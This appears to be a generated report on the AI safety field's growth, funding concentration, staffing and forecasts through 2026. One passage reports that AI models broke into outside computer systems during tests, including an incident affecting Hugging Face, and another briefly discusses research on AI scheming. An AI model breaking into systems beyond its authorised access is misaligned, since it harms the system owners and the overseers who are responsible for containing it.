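The number of arXiv papers grew by 22% in 2022, 108% in 2023, 146% in 2024 and 74% in 2025. Growth therefore accelerated sharply in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. At the conferences, it accelerated a year later, between 2023 and 2024, which is roughly the delay you would expect from the time it takes to review papers. NeurIPS, for example, now closes submissions in May for a meeting in December.

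The growth is harder to attribute to other events in 2023. In May hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In November governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first international summit on AI safety, and Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes. The summit came too late to explain much of the growth in 2023. The extinction statement could have contributed, especially by making the subject more respectable, but annual counts can't separate its effect from ChatGPT's.

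Having a powerful language model to experiment on was more useful to researchers than either event. According to ETO, the number of articles on language models grew by 886% between 2019 and 2024, doubling every year and a half. Safety papers seem to have followed the general move to these systems, and then grown somewhat faster than language model papers overall.

Political events had a more direct effect on jobs. About 135 of the 1,100 listed staff work at the British institute, its American counterpart or the European Union's AI Office, which opened in 2024. None of the three existed before 2023. The number of policy and governance staff appears to grow faster from around 2023, although a straight line also fits the numbers from 2010 to 2025 well. Technical staff numbers began growing faster around 2020, before ChatGPT, in line with the wave of organisations that started in 2021 and 2022.

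### The alarm of 2026

Public attention rose abruptly in the second half of 2026. Several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. The best known of these incidents affected Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and a legal group has sued OpenAI over it. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction.

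The pollster David Shor, quoted by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, found that the importance of AI to American voters rose as much in one week after the resignation as in the whole previous year. In Shor's polling, 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. Politicians also reacted quickly. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI", and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told a reporter that a meeting with one member of Congress grew to about six as others dropped in.

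None of this can have affected the conference counts so far. The deadline in NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* was 6 May, months before the disclosures and Coxon's resignation. The rise from 6.1% to 8.3% in 2026 came from papers that ICLR and ICML had accepted before those events. Conference papers could first reflect the alarm in 2027, and after recent epidemics the number of scientists publishing peaked up to two years after the emergency began. Preprint counts may change sooner, but arXiv's new limit on submissions and the spread of AI-assisted writing will make any change hard to interpret.

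The number of AI safety jobs may grow before the number of papers does. On 3 December 2026, according to Reuters, the White House said that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The agreement creates a situation like the one after Three Mile Island, when demand for risk analysts exceeded the supply for several years. As in the nuclear industry, many of the new jobs will probably involve checking and compliance rather than research. Companies could also meet part of the commitment by moving existing employees into a team with a new name. The number of people counted in 2027 could therefore jump without much change in the amount of research.

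### Compared with earlier fields

Climate change is the only earlier risk field with a long series of publication counts reasonably comparable to ETO's. Both counts come from large databases that cover many disciplines, and both use broad definitions. Adjusted for the growth of science as a whole, ETO's figures imply that AI safety's share of all research rose by about 27% a year between 2018 and 2023. Climate change's share rose by almost 9% a year from 1991 to 2010. AI safety grew about three times as fast by this measure, but the comparison favors AI safety because it sets five years of rapid growth in a young field against 19 years in a more established one. Annual output on climate change doubled in 4.1 years during its fastest reliably measured period, in the 2000s, compared with 2.4 years for AI safety.

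Head counts also suggest that AI safety has grown faster than climate science did. In 1989 the climate science community was not much smaller than AI safety was in 2022, and it doubled about every six and a half years until 2015. The number of AI safety staff doubled in 2.1 years. This comparison is rougher, partly because the AI safety figure includes policy and advocacy staff.

Reactor safety and asteroid research seem to have no data series that allows a like-for-like comparison, because the records are mainly budgets, completed risk assessments and asteroid discoveries.

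Nuclear winter research may have grown faster than AI safety did at a similar size. It had about 300 scientists within a few years of the first calculation in 1982, while technical AI safety took about two decades to reach 300 full-time equivalents. COVID-19 research grew far faster than either. But most of the scientists who worked on nuclear winter and COVID-19 came from other fields, and the same is probably true of many of the people who now publish on AI safety.

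## Who funds, employs and hosts AI safety research

Philanthropic funders expect to give more than three times as much to AI safety in 2026 as they did in 2025, and over half of the money still comes through one grantmaker. The MacArthur Foundation's exit from nuclear security hurt that field because so few others funded it. How much a similar exit would hurt AI safety depends on who counts as part of the field, since most people who write safety papers have no known link to its main funders.

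### One grantmaker's share

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is a regularly updated list of funders, kept by a platform that also makes grants itself. Its figures, some of them estimates, give these totals:

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
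| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** |

Some money appears in the grant totals twice, for example when Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes small grants of its own. Many of the largest grants also cover several years. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Recipients' spending will therefore rise more slowly than the grant totals.

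Coefficient Giving provided 72% of the listed money in 2025 and should provide about 54% in 2026. To replace that money, the other funders would have had to give 260% more in 2025 and would have to give 117% more in 2026. To replace MacArthur's money in nuclear security, the other funders in that field would have had to give 82% more.

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each share s, adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the result:

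effective number of funders = 1 / Σs²

Ten equal funders would give a value of 10. The value for AI safety was 1.8 in 2025 and should be about 3.0 in 2026. These figures overstate the variety of funding sources, because one fortune can supply several funders. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round this year. Coefficient Giving's other donors gave more than $200 million through it in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, but that sum covers all its causes, including global health.

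Coefficient is also the philanthropic funder that research papers acknowledge most often. Of the safety papers accepted by the three main machine-learning conferences since 2019, 120 credit it under its former name, Open Philanthropy. Ten credit the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026.

Manifund's totals leave out governments and AI companies' own safety teams. One of the largest public grant programmes is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute created for independent researchers. It has more than £27 million, some of it from industry. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* puts the total at $34 million, so OpenAI's $7.5 million is more than a fifth of the fund. In the United States, two government agencies run AI Forge, which offers university teams about $1.5 million each for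 a year's work on subjects such as interpretability and control.

Few people decide where the philanthropic money goes. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guesses that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. At this year's expected total, each would direct between $31 million and $62 million. Hazell worked at Coefficient Giving until early 2026, and regularly saw promising proposals rejected or delayed because nobody had time to assess them. Coefficient Giving has since sped up, and approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its investigator, which reduces delays but means fewer people check each decision.

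### Fortunes that depend on AI companies

Most of the new money charities hope for is in shares of two AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion in March 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In 2024 it gave away $7.6 million, including $950,000 for safety research at Berkeley. It has promised at least $1 billion for 2026, but much of that is for medicine and other causes.

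The $250 million in the table is Manifund's estimate for the foundation's "AI resilience" programme, which also covers biological threats, cybersecurity and young people's use of AI. The part closest to AI safety research would pay for independent testing, industry standards and what OpenAI calls foundational research. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of the programme's grants.

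Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at $83 each. At that price, its seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their stakes is worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites estimates from TechCrunch that assume a price of about $95. They put employees' pledges at $23 billion, the company's matching donations at $53 billion, and a separate Anthropic fund for public benefit at $80 billion.

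Nobody knows how much of this will pay for safety research. The public benefit fund's first commitment was $200 million to study AI's effects on workers, and many employees may prefer to give to global health or animal welfare. But a small part would transform the field. If 2.5% of the employees' pledges and matching donations went to AI safety in a single year, that money would equal all the funding that Manifund expects for 2026.

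The money could also arrive late or shrink. Most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* points out that the founders can withdraw their pledges and that the shares fell below the offer price within a week.

Having more donors normally makes a field's income steadier, because some do well while others do badly. This works much less well if their fortunes rise and fall together. Suppose that n donors have equally large fortunes, that each fortune typically varies by σ from year to year, and that ρ is the correlation between any two of them (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always move together). The typical variation in their combined wealth is

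σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

If each donor's wealth has a standard deviation (σ) of 50%, the combined wealth of ten donors has a standard deviation of about 16% when their fortunes are uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.8 it is 45%, and having a hundred donors instead of ten makes almost no difference. OpenAI and Anthropic compete, so one can gain at the other's expense, which lowers the correlation, but a general loss of confidence in AI would hurt both. Moskovitz and Tuna were also early investors in Anthropic. They moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, but the stake's value still depends on Anthropic.

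A crash would be harmless only if the technology itself had stalled, which would probably make AI less dangerous. Share prices could also fall because interest rates rise, or because an accident leads governments to restrict AI, and demand for safety research would be highest after an accident. The biosecurity researcher Jeff Kaufman argued in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that charities would at least not have to return donations if Anthropic's value fell, whereas some recipients had to after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

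Donors with AI shares may also prefer research that does not slow the companies down. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has written that its employees could become major donors to nonprofits that might review its safety claims. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies and their executives, while Epoch AI accepts money from the companies. According to Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, several other safety organisations had no published policy on donations from the companies' staff.

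### Inside the companies

In March 2026 a Bloomberg columnist, writing in Mint, published an outside estimate of the number of safety staff at four leading AI companies. The companies had declined to give figures, so the columnist asked the London firm Glass.ai to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of the companies' more than 11,000 employees.

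OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimate too low but again offered no numbers of their own. Anthropic said that all its key teams worked on safety, and that the figure of 119 for its staff left out many people whose main job was to reduce risks. This objection is reasonable, because a search of job titles cannot show how people spend their time. But Glass.ai also counted generously, including temporary fellows and people who report software flaws for a reward. Its figure for Anthropic is about three times the 40 safety researchers in the list of dedicated organisations described earlier. A full-time-equivalent count from the companies would largely resolve the disagreement.

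In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published a post titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". The companies' treatment of inconvenient research provides some evidence for this advice. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that lawyers and communications staff searched papers for anything unflattering, which discouraged people from starting projects they might not be able to publish. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to one safety team in 2023 and dissolved the team within a year.

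According to *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact* (Albergotti, 2025), Anthropic's founders think the best way to keep powerful models safe is to build them first, with safety in mind. This gives safety researchers one reason to stay at AI companies. Those who leave may also lose access to the most advanced models. How much access they lose varies, since some company employees say they have little more than academics do.

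Lack of outside funding is no longer a strong reason for researchers to stay at AI companies. If all 373 people left and each cost an outside employer $1 million a year, the total would be about a fifth of the philanthropic funding expected for 2026. Coefficient Giving is openly encouraging company staff to start their own projects, although as a funder it has an interest in finding more founders to support. The effect on the companies is harder to predict. The field would gain researchers if the companies replaced those who left with equally careful people. Otherwise, the most advanced models might get less internal scrutiny, and outside researchers could make up for that only if the companies gave them access.

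### Two hubs and a wider map

The community around the dedicated organisations is concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, where many of its members share offices, friends and sometimes homes. Some of the new money is increasing this concentration. BlueDot Impact moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026 and is building a campus there for more than 200 people. All of the OpenAI Foundation's open jobs are there too. Exceptions include the Astralis Foundation, which focuses on Europe and Asia, and a new €50 million fund in Berlin.

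Recruitment is more spread out, because university groups introduce many students to the subject. But these groups also rely on the field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving. Kairos, an organisation that supports them, has raised $50 million from it for two years of work.

Of the six institutions that published the most papers from 2019 to 2024, by ETO's broad count, only Stanford and Berkeley are in the Bay Area, and none is in London. Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh comes first and Tsinghua University in Beijing second. Chinese institutions contributed to 6,772 articles in that period and American ones to 11,829, but Chinese output grew far faster. If growth was steady in both countries, China published about 2,100 articles in 2024 and the United States about 2,500. At the same growth rates, China would have moved ahead in 2025.

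A narrower count by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, also shows a rise, from about 36 Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced AI in June 2025 to 57 in April 2026. Monthly counts vary a lot, though, and arXiv submissions in general would have grown by about a third over those ten months. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), 20 of the 28 main Chinese groups are at universities. The article quotes the writer Nick Corvino as saying that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". Foreign nonprofits must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, which makes it hard for American philanthropists to fill the gap. Chinese research thus makes the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving but ties it more closely to universities.

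Papers from outside the dedicated organisations are becoming more common at the main conferences too. Between 2019 and 2026, safety papers with a known link to a dedicated organisation or funder increased from 5 to 150, while those without one increased from 4 to 804. The 2019 figures are tiny, but the growth since then is large enough to be real. Over the whole period, only about 5% of safety papers credit Coefficient Giving, far below its share of philanthropic funding. The share of papers it supported is somewhat higher, because researchers on training programmes it funds may thank only the programme.

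### Is a close-knit field a weakness?

Critics of the dedicated community say that people who live, work and socialise together come to share blind spots. Transformer gives the example of mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal steps. Some academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream research and rediscover existing methods. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has called the surge of interest misguided and blames it on the preferences of grantmakers and Anthropic's leaders.

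One group of researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape-language research of the 1970s. They argued that in both cases a small group of scientists wanted to find something remarkable and read too much into ambiguous behaviour. The critics take the risk of scheming seriously and want stricter experiments.

The funding process has similar ties. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked a panel of outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. The four panel members it has named include the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI, both AI safety organisations. They know the subject well but may share the assumptions of the applicants they assess.

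Members of the AI safety community defend working with people they already know on the grounds that it saves time when AI is changing quickly. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, said that a stranger needs vetting but an acquaintance does not. For years the community also had little choice but to rely on its own contacts, because most academics dismissed its subject. Young fields often start this way. Early climate modellers and the first users of Feynman diagrams also learned mainly from people they knew. But both groups soon had to convince physicists or meteorologists outside their circle. An AI safety researcher can get a grant, a job and an audience without convincing outsiders, which makes insularity a greater risk than close friendships alone would.

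The divide with the clearest numerical evidence is between AI safety and AI ethics, which studies current harms such as discrimination. Roytburg and Miller's 2025 analysis of conference papers from both fields found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field. If researchers chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50% if the two groups were the same size, and about 63% if one were three times as large as the other. Around 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the fields, so contact between them depends on few people.

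Some separation between AI safety and AI ethics research is normal, because the two subjects need different methods. A specialist in deceptive models and one in biased hiring software may have little reason to write a paper together. But both study systems that do something their designers did not intend, and both need companies to allow independent tests. A safety researcher who never reads ethics papers could easily miss useful methods for such tests.

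### Could the field support itself?

Whether AI safety shows Snodin and Kinniment's three signs of a self-sustaining field depends heavily on the definition.

| Sign | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse, steady funding | Yes | Not for the dedicated organisations |
| Many groups seeking funds | Yes | Yes |
| Agreement on the main problems | Weak | Partial |

Under ETO's broad definition, the field easily passes the test for funding. Its most productive institution, Carnegie Mellon, contributed to only about 1% of the articles, and universities, technology companies and public science agencies in many countries pay for the work. If Coefficient Giving closed, total funding would hardly change. But this may not be a single field. Someone who makes image recognition more reliable and someone who studies discrimination in lending may have no research problems in common,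 so the broad definition probably covers several research communities that can each support themselves.

Under the narrow definition, much of the research at the main conferences would also continue without Coefficient Giving, since most of it has no known link to the dedicated funders. But few of the papers with no such link are about deceptive models or ways to control untrustworthy ones, and research on these subjects depends much more on the dedicated organisations.

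Those organisations do not yet pass the funding test, but they are closer than they were in 2025. Without Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation's uncertain contribution and Moskovitz's share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, the field would still have about $570 million of the money expected for 2026, roughly what it received from all its philanthropic funders in 2025. It could therefore survive at about its 2025 size, although groups that have expanded on large new grants would have to make deep cuts.

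Many people want funding for AI safety research. When Manifund's grantmaking.ai programme offered $1 million in 2026, it received 581 applications and funded 33 projects. Members of the field disagree about priorities, as the dispute over interpretability shows, and some want to halt AI development while others work for the companies developing it. Anthropic's employees could greatly increase the number of donors from spring 2027, when most of them can start to give away their shares. But if they all follow the advice of the same few dozen grantmakers, they will add few independent judgements about what to fund.

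## Forecasts of AI safety's size and how they have fared

AI safety's dependence on a few funders will change as the field grows, and several people have tried to forecast its size. CSET's forecasts from publication data are too recent to score. Other forecasts, made in 2021 and 2022, were fairly close on the number of researchers and on the number of papers a year or two ahead, but far too low on funding.

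### A curve from September 2022

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022), published two months before ChatGPT's release, listed organisations working to reduce the risk of AI destroying humanity's future and estimated the full-time-equivalent staff of each. McAleese reconstructed past totals by assuming that each organisation had grown steadily from zero in its founding year, then fitted an exponential curve to those totals. The curve rose 28% a year and reached 484 technical researchers in 2025. The September 2025 list of dedicated organisations had 620, so the forecast was 22% too low.

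The growth rate was more accurate than this suggests. The fitted curve gave only a little over 200 for 2022, whereas McAleese's own estimate for that year was about 300. Growth of 28% a year from 300 gives 629 in 2025, almost exactly the later count. The 2022 estimate was itself very uncertain, with a range of 99 to 558.

The close match is partly luck, because the 620 comes from a revised list. That list includes more than a dozen groups that existed by 2022 but that McAleese had not named, such as the Stanford Center for AI Safety, with 20 staff. Together they have over 100 staff, which is most of the gap of 136 between the forecast and the count. But the new list also omits the 2022 list's row for 80 independent researchers, students and trainees, which lowers the count. Separating the forecast's error from the effect of recounting would require applying the same list to both years.

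Recounting matters even more for the number of organisations. McAleese expected it to grow 14% a year and double from 20 to 40 by 2029, but the 2025 list already has 68. Compared with the original count of 20, that looks like growth of 50% a year. But 39 of the organisations on the new list date from 2022 or earlier, and growth from 39 to 68 in three years is only about 20% a year.

One reader noticed that the revisions to past years were all upwards. The first series showed fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, and the second showed more than 100. Part of the increase comes from the newer method, which inflates the early years, but some people had also been working on the problem for years before the list included them. The reader suggested that if the same thing happens again, the true number today could be 50 to 100% higher than the list shows.

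### Papers and grants on Metaculus

Forecasting platforms offer a cleaner test because they settle what to count before anyone makes a forecast. One such platform, Metaculus, combines its users' estimates. Its question *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published* (2021) covered a year of papers on arXiv, and Metaculus also had six-month and two-year versions. Two other Metaculus questions concerned the AI grants of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. *How much will Open Philanthropy grant in their focus area* (2021) covered grants for 2021, and *How much money will Open Philanthropy grant towards AI risk reduction* (2021) covered grants for 2025.

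| What users forecast | Median forecast | Middle half of forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, six months to June 2021 | 287 | – | 260 |
| Papers, year to January 2022 | 583 | 497–689 | 560 |
| Papers, two years to February 2023 | 1,464 | 1,184–1,763 | 1,211 |
| AI grants in 2021 | $50.3 million | $30.5–95.6 million | $64.1 million |
| AI grants in 2025 | $75.5 million | $45.7–119.1 million | about $351 million (funder's figure) |

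The three forecasts of papers were all too high, but only by 10%, 4% and 21%. On a similar question about all AI papers, users of the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2021) expected 10,793 over three months of 2020, and the actual number was 10,808. Paper counts seem to be unusually easy to forecast. In one batch of 16 resolved numerical questions about AI on Metaculus, only two results fell within the middle half of the forecasts, when about eight should have, and both were paper counts. A year's output is the result of thousands of separate decisions, so it seldom moves far from its trend in a few months.

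These questions all closed before the boom in AI safety papers. A longer Metaculus question covers 2021 to 2026 and is due to resolve on 31 December. Its last median forecast, from February 2025, was 7,121 papers. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 7,672 on arXiv by the end of 2025, and its total would reach about 11,500 by the end of 2026 even if output stayed at the 2025 rate. The two counts use different rules, but the Metaculus count for 2021 was higher, so the result will probably be well above the forecast. In the ten-year version of the question, Metaculus users expected 14,500 papers by February 2031. At the 2025 rate, the *Genealogy*'s count would pass that in 2027.

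The forecast for grants in 2025 was much less accurate. Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $351 million to technical safety, security and field-building that year, 4.6 times the median forecast of $75.5 million. Metaculus lists the question as awaiting a result. The result will depend on which grants count, but no reasonable choice would bring the total close to the median. The question stayed open until May 2025, after the funder had committed $168 million in 2024 alone, but many of the 23 forecasts may have been years old by then. In 2021, forecasters put a 23% chance on the funder giving less than $10 million for AI risk in 2030.

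The forecasters had no steady trend to extend, because the funder's AI grants had fallen from $63 million in 2019 to $15 million in 2020. A few people set this budget, and they can triple it in a year if they change their minds about how urgent the problem is. Forecasts of the field's size that depend on its funding are therefore uncertain too.

### Technical staff in 2028

The simplest forecast takes the 620 technical staff of 2025 and applies a constant growth rate for three years:

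| Annual growth | Where the rate comes from | Technical staff in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | Curve fitted to 2010–25 | 1,100 |
| 26% | Rise from 300 to 600 in 2022–25 | 1,240 |
| 28% | McAleese's 2022 curve | 1,300 |
| 35% | Rise from 30 in 2015 to 620 | 1,540 |

The last row uses the recollection of someone who was around the field in 2015 and thought it had at most 30 people then, whereas the fitted series has about 50. This difference of about 20 people makes the 2028 forecast 18% higher than one based on McAleese's rate.

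Funding makes the upper half of the table seem more likely. Philanthropic grants came to about $500,000 per listed staff member in 2025, counting policy and advocacy staff. If grants reach the $1.85 billion expected for 2026 and staff grow by 26%, the figure will be about $1.3 million. Some of that money is for later years or for computing, and philanthropy doesn't pay everyone on the list, but so much extra money is very likely to speed up hiring at least a little. A list kept by the same rules would probably show between 1,100 and 1,500 technical staff in 2028, though the number could be well outside that range.

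The next count will probably use different rules. The training programme MATS commissioned a census of the field's staff and spending in spring 2026, and *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), written by the contractor who collected the data, describes the difficulties. One funder held senior positions at four organisations and could be counted four times, while the contractor was not counted at all. Another organisation helps young researchers work on many global problems and spends perhaps 10 to 25% of its effort on AI. The contractor expects such mixed cases to become far more common. If the census total is far from 620, most of the difference may again come from counting differently.

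### When safety would exceed all papers

Safety's share of papers at the three leading machine-learning conferences rose from 1.0% in 2022 to 8.3% in 2026, growing by an average factor of 1.7 a year. Extrapolating that exponential growth gives a share of 69% in 2030 and an impossible 117% in 2031.

Growth has already slowed. Before rounding, the share in 2024 was 2.7 times that of the year before. The multiple was 1.5 in 2025 and just under 1.4 in 2026, though the 2026 figure still lacks NeurIPS. In percentage points, the annual increase has hardly changed since 2023, at roughly two to two and a half points. The same data therefore support very different forecasts:

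| Assumption | Share in 2028 | Share in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold a year, the average since 2022 | 24% | 117% |
| 1.37-fold a year, as in 2026 | 16% | 41% |
| 2.3 points a year, the average since 2023 | 13% | 20% |

The last row seems the most believable, because it fits the past three years and doesn't require two-fifths of machine-learning research to be about safety within five years. An S-curve would fit too, but its ceiling would be a guess. The 2027 share will help to choose between the rows, although a straight line implies 10.6% and growth at the 2026 rate implies 11.5%, a difference of less than one percentage point.

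### Grants as a warning of a crash

All these projections assume that nothing interrupts the trend. The most obvious threat is a crash in the value of AI companies, because so much of the field's money depends on it. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked people involved in the field how likely the leading companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One reported that Claude's estimate was 10% and that their own guess would have been higher.

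Potential growth in funding is just as hard to forecast. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year to all causes once both companies are public. If 5% went to AI safety, the field would receive $1.9 billion to $5 billion a year. If giving then fell by 80% along with the companies' value, that would drop to $0.4 billion to $1 billion, less than the field expects for 2026.

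Such a fall would show up in new commitments before staff numbers, since recipients of multi-year grants would go on paying salaries. So far, new commitments are rising steeply. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. A single decision can dominate a monthly total, though. The funder recently approved $160 million, almost half its 2025 total, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

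A pause in grantmaking doesn't always mean that money is short. Coefficient Giving suspended an open call for AI governance proposals partly so that its staff could spend more time seeking out projects themselves, according to Hazell. The number of grantmakers is therefore also worth tracking. Luke Muehlhauser, now a managing director at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire this money would usually go unspent for another year.

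### Applications after an accident

A serious accident could draw people into the field much faster than any of these curves imply. The increase should appear first in applications to fellowships, the short training programmes through which many people enter the field, because people can apply within weeks. Application numbers are already very high. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) cites acceptance rates of 3 to 10% at the selective full-time programmes. The Anthropic Fellows Program accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants.

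Application totals measure interest, but they count many people more than once because people often apply to several programmes. They are also a poor guide to how many researchers the field will gain, and the number of places is a better one. If a programme has 100 places and already rejects more than nine in ten applicants, doubling the applications adds no researchers unless the programme also finds more mentors and money.

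The projections for 2028 look low compared with the output of training programmes. MATS began with 5 fellows and now runs several cohorts a year of around 100, and it reports that over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety or security. At that rate, two cohorts a year would produce about 160 such people. Growth of 21 to 26% from a base of 620 requires only 130 to 160 additional staff in the first year, and many other programmes train people as well. The list may grow more slowly than these figures suggest because some fellows already worked in the field, some will leave it, and others join AI companies, whose safety staff the list probably undercounts.

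The main unknown is how many fellows stay in AI safety. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* describes a dataset of more than 600 alumni that could show how many still work in the field one, two or three years later, but does not calculate those numbers.

Programmes also broaden as they grow. Anthropic's fellowship now covers economics and the performance of machine-learning systems, according to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*, so not every place on it is in safety research. Project lists can show where newcomers are heading before any papers appear, so Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* reads the projects offered by four programmes as bets on what the next researchers should study.

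MATS closed applications for its winter 2027 cohort on 6 September 2026, so the summer round will be the first to show the full effect of the autumn's alarm about AI.

### Jobs created by rules

Legal requirements would affect job advertisements before anything else. The White House's agreement with six AI companies is voluntary, but a law with similar terms would oblige companies to hire even without foundation funding. The advertisements would show how many of the new jobs were in research and how many in auditing and compliance.

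Some of the most ambitious hiring at present is unrelated to regulation. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* reports that the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, founded by the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and to have 30 to 100 by September 2027. If it reaches 100, it will have added 16% to the 2025 count of technical staff, nearly a year of growth on the fitted curve. Hiring targets often slip, so the number hired by January will be a useful early check.

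### When AI systems do the research

McAleese made one more forecast in 2022, that the number of papers and posts would grow at the same rate as the number of researchers. It rests on Lotka's law, a regularity in how unevenly researchers publish:

Y = C / X^n

Here Y is the number of people who have published X items, C is the number who have published one, and n is usually about 2. On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, McAleese found that n was 2.3 and C was 80 over six months. The formula then gives about 16 people with two posts and 6 with three. Doubling C doubles each of these numbers, and so the total output.

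This forecast failed. Technical staff roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, while the number of AI safety papers on arXiv rose ninefold. Authors outside the dedicated organisations wrote many of the additional papers. The formula also assumes that n stays the same, so that a larger field has the same mix of occasional and prolific authors. AI tools that help everyone write more would make that assumption false.

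AI that does part of the research is a deeper problem for headcounts. If it saves a fraction f of the time that a piece of work takes, each person can do

1 / (1 − f)

times as much. Business Today reports a statement by Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, that Claude now handles 90% of coding work. Suppose that coding used to take half of a safety researcher's time and that AI saves 90% of it. Then f is 0.45, and each researcher can do 1.8 times as much. The 620 people on the 2025 list could do the work of about 1,130, the same gain as three years of growth at 21%, and the headcount would not change at all.

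The estimate depends heavily on how much of the work people still do. The multiple is 10 when f is 0.9 and 100 when f is 0.99. But if checking the AI's code takes up half of the time saved, f falls to 0.225 and the multiple to 1.3. A forecast of effective research capacity therefore needs data on how researchers spend their hours, which none of the counts of the field include.

Author lists may soon become unreliable as well. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 63% chance that one of the three leading conferences will publish an AI-written paper before 2028.

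Spending on computing is probably the best early sign of this change. MATS already spends more on each fellow's computing ($2,000 a week) than on their stipend ($1,250 a week). Anthropic's programme provides about $15,000 a month for computing and, in the United States, a stipend of about $16,700 a month. OpenAI's first fellowship for outside safety researchers runs from September 2026 to February 2027. It includes computing support and credits for using the company's models but no access to its internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026).

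Safety researchers use some of this computing to train models and run experiments, which they already needed to do before AI could help with their work. But if computing budgets per person keep rising while fellowship places level off, the field's research capacity could grow quickly in years when its headcount barely changes.
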